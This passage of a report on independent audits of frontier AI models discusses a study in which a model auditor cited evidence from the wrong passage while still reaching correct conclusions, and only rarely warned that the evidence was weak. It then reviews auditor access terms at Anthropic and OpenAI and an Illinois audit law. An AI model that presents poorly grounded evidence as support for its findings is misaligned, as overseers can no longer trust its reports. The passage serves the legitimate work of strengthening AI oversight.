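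All 60 reports written with evidence from the wrong passage received the worst possible score for misuse, but 39 of them still scored at least 4 for correctness. The model could read the passage itself, so it often reached the right conclusion and then attached irrelevant evidence to it. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The number of citations did not reveal the problem, because reports cited about ten pieces of internal evidence whether it came from the right passage or the wrong one.

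Yoo tested one small model as the auditor and no people, so the rates may be quite different for a human auditor or a stronger model. The benefit of combining both kinds of evidence is also uncertain, because the combined package contained about 23 items and the key sentences only about three. Irrelevant evidence could be more likely to lead to a wrong conclusion in a real safety audit, because the passage in Yoo's study contained the answer, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden property may have little to rely on except the internal evidence.

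An auditor can use Yoo's control. In the invented case, a colleague could shuffle the signals among the sessions and ask the report's author, whether a person or a model, to assess the property again. The shuffled data contain about 99 exceptions, so the author should now reject the property, and an author who doesn't reject it wasn't using the signal.

### What access auditors have now

The auditor needs inside access to answer most of the questions in this case, including access to the list of 1,000 candidates, the templates, the activations and the training history. Seth and Sankarapu examined seven governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. None fully matched its requirements to the access independent verifiers typically had under 2024 and 2025 agreements.

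Access at Anthropic has since improved. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Under the earlier terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's own report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic had the right to block publication, although it redacted nothing.

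Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so and to publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know they are relying on METR's judgment, but they can't repeat the reasoning.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

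According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, their raw written reasoning, many past transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. The transcripts might reveal a problem like the 300 templates, but the published terms don't mention activations, which an auditor would need to recompute the signal.

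Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Such conversations matter for an audit like this one because the engineers who tried the other 999 candidates may be the only people who know those candidates existed.

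Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A statistical claim about a model lapses whenever the developer retrains it, which can happen before the next audit. Auditors working under the law should therefore name the version they examined and say which findings will lapse when the developer replaces it.
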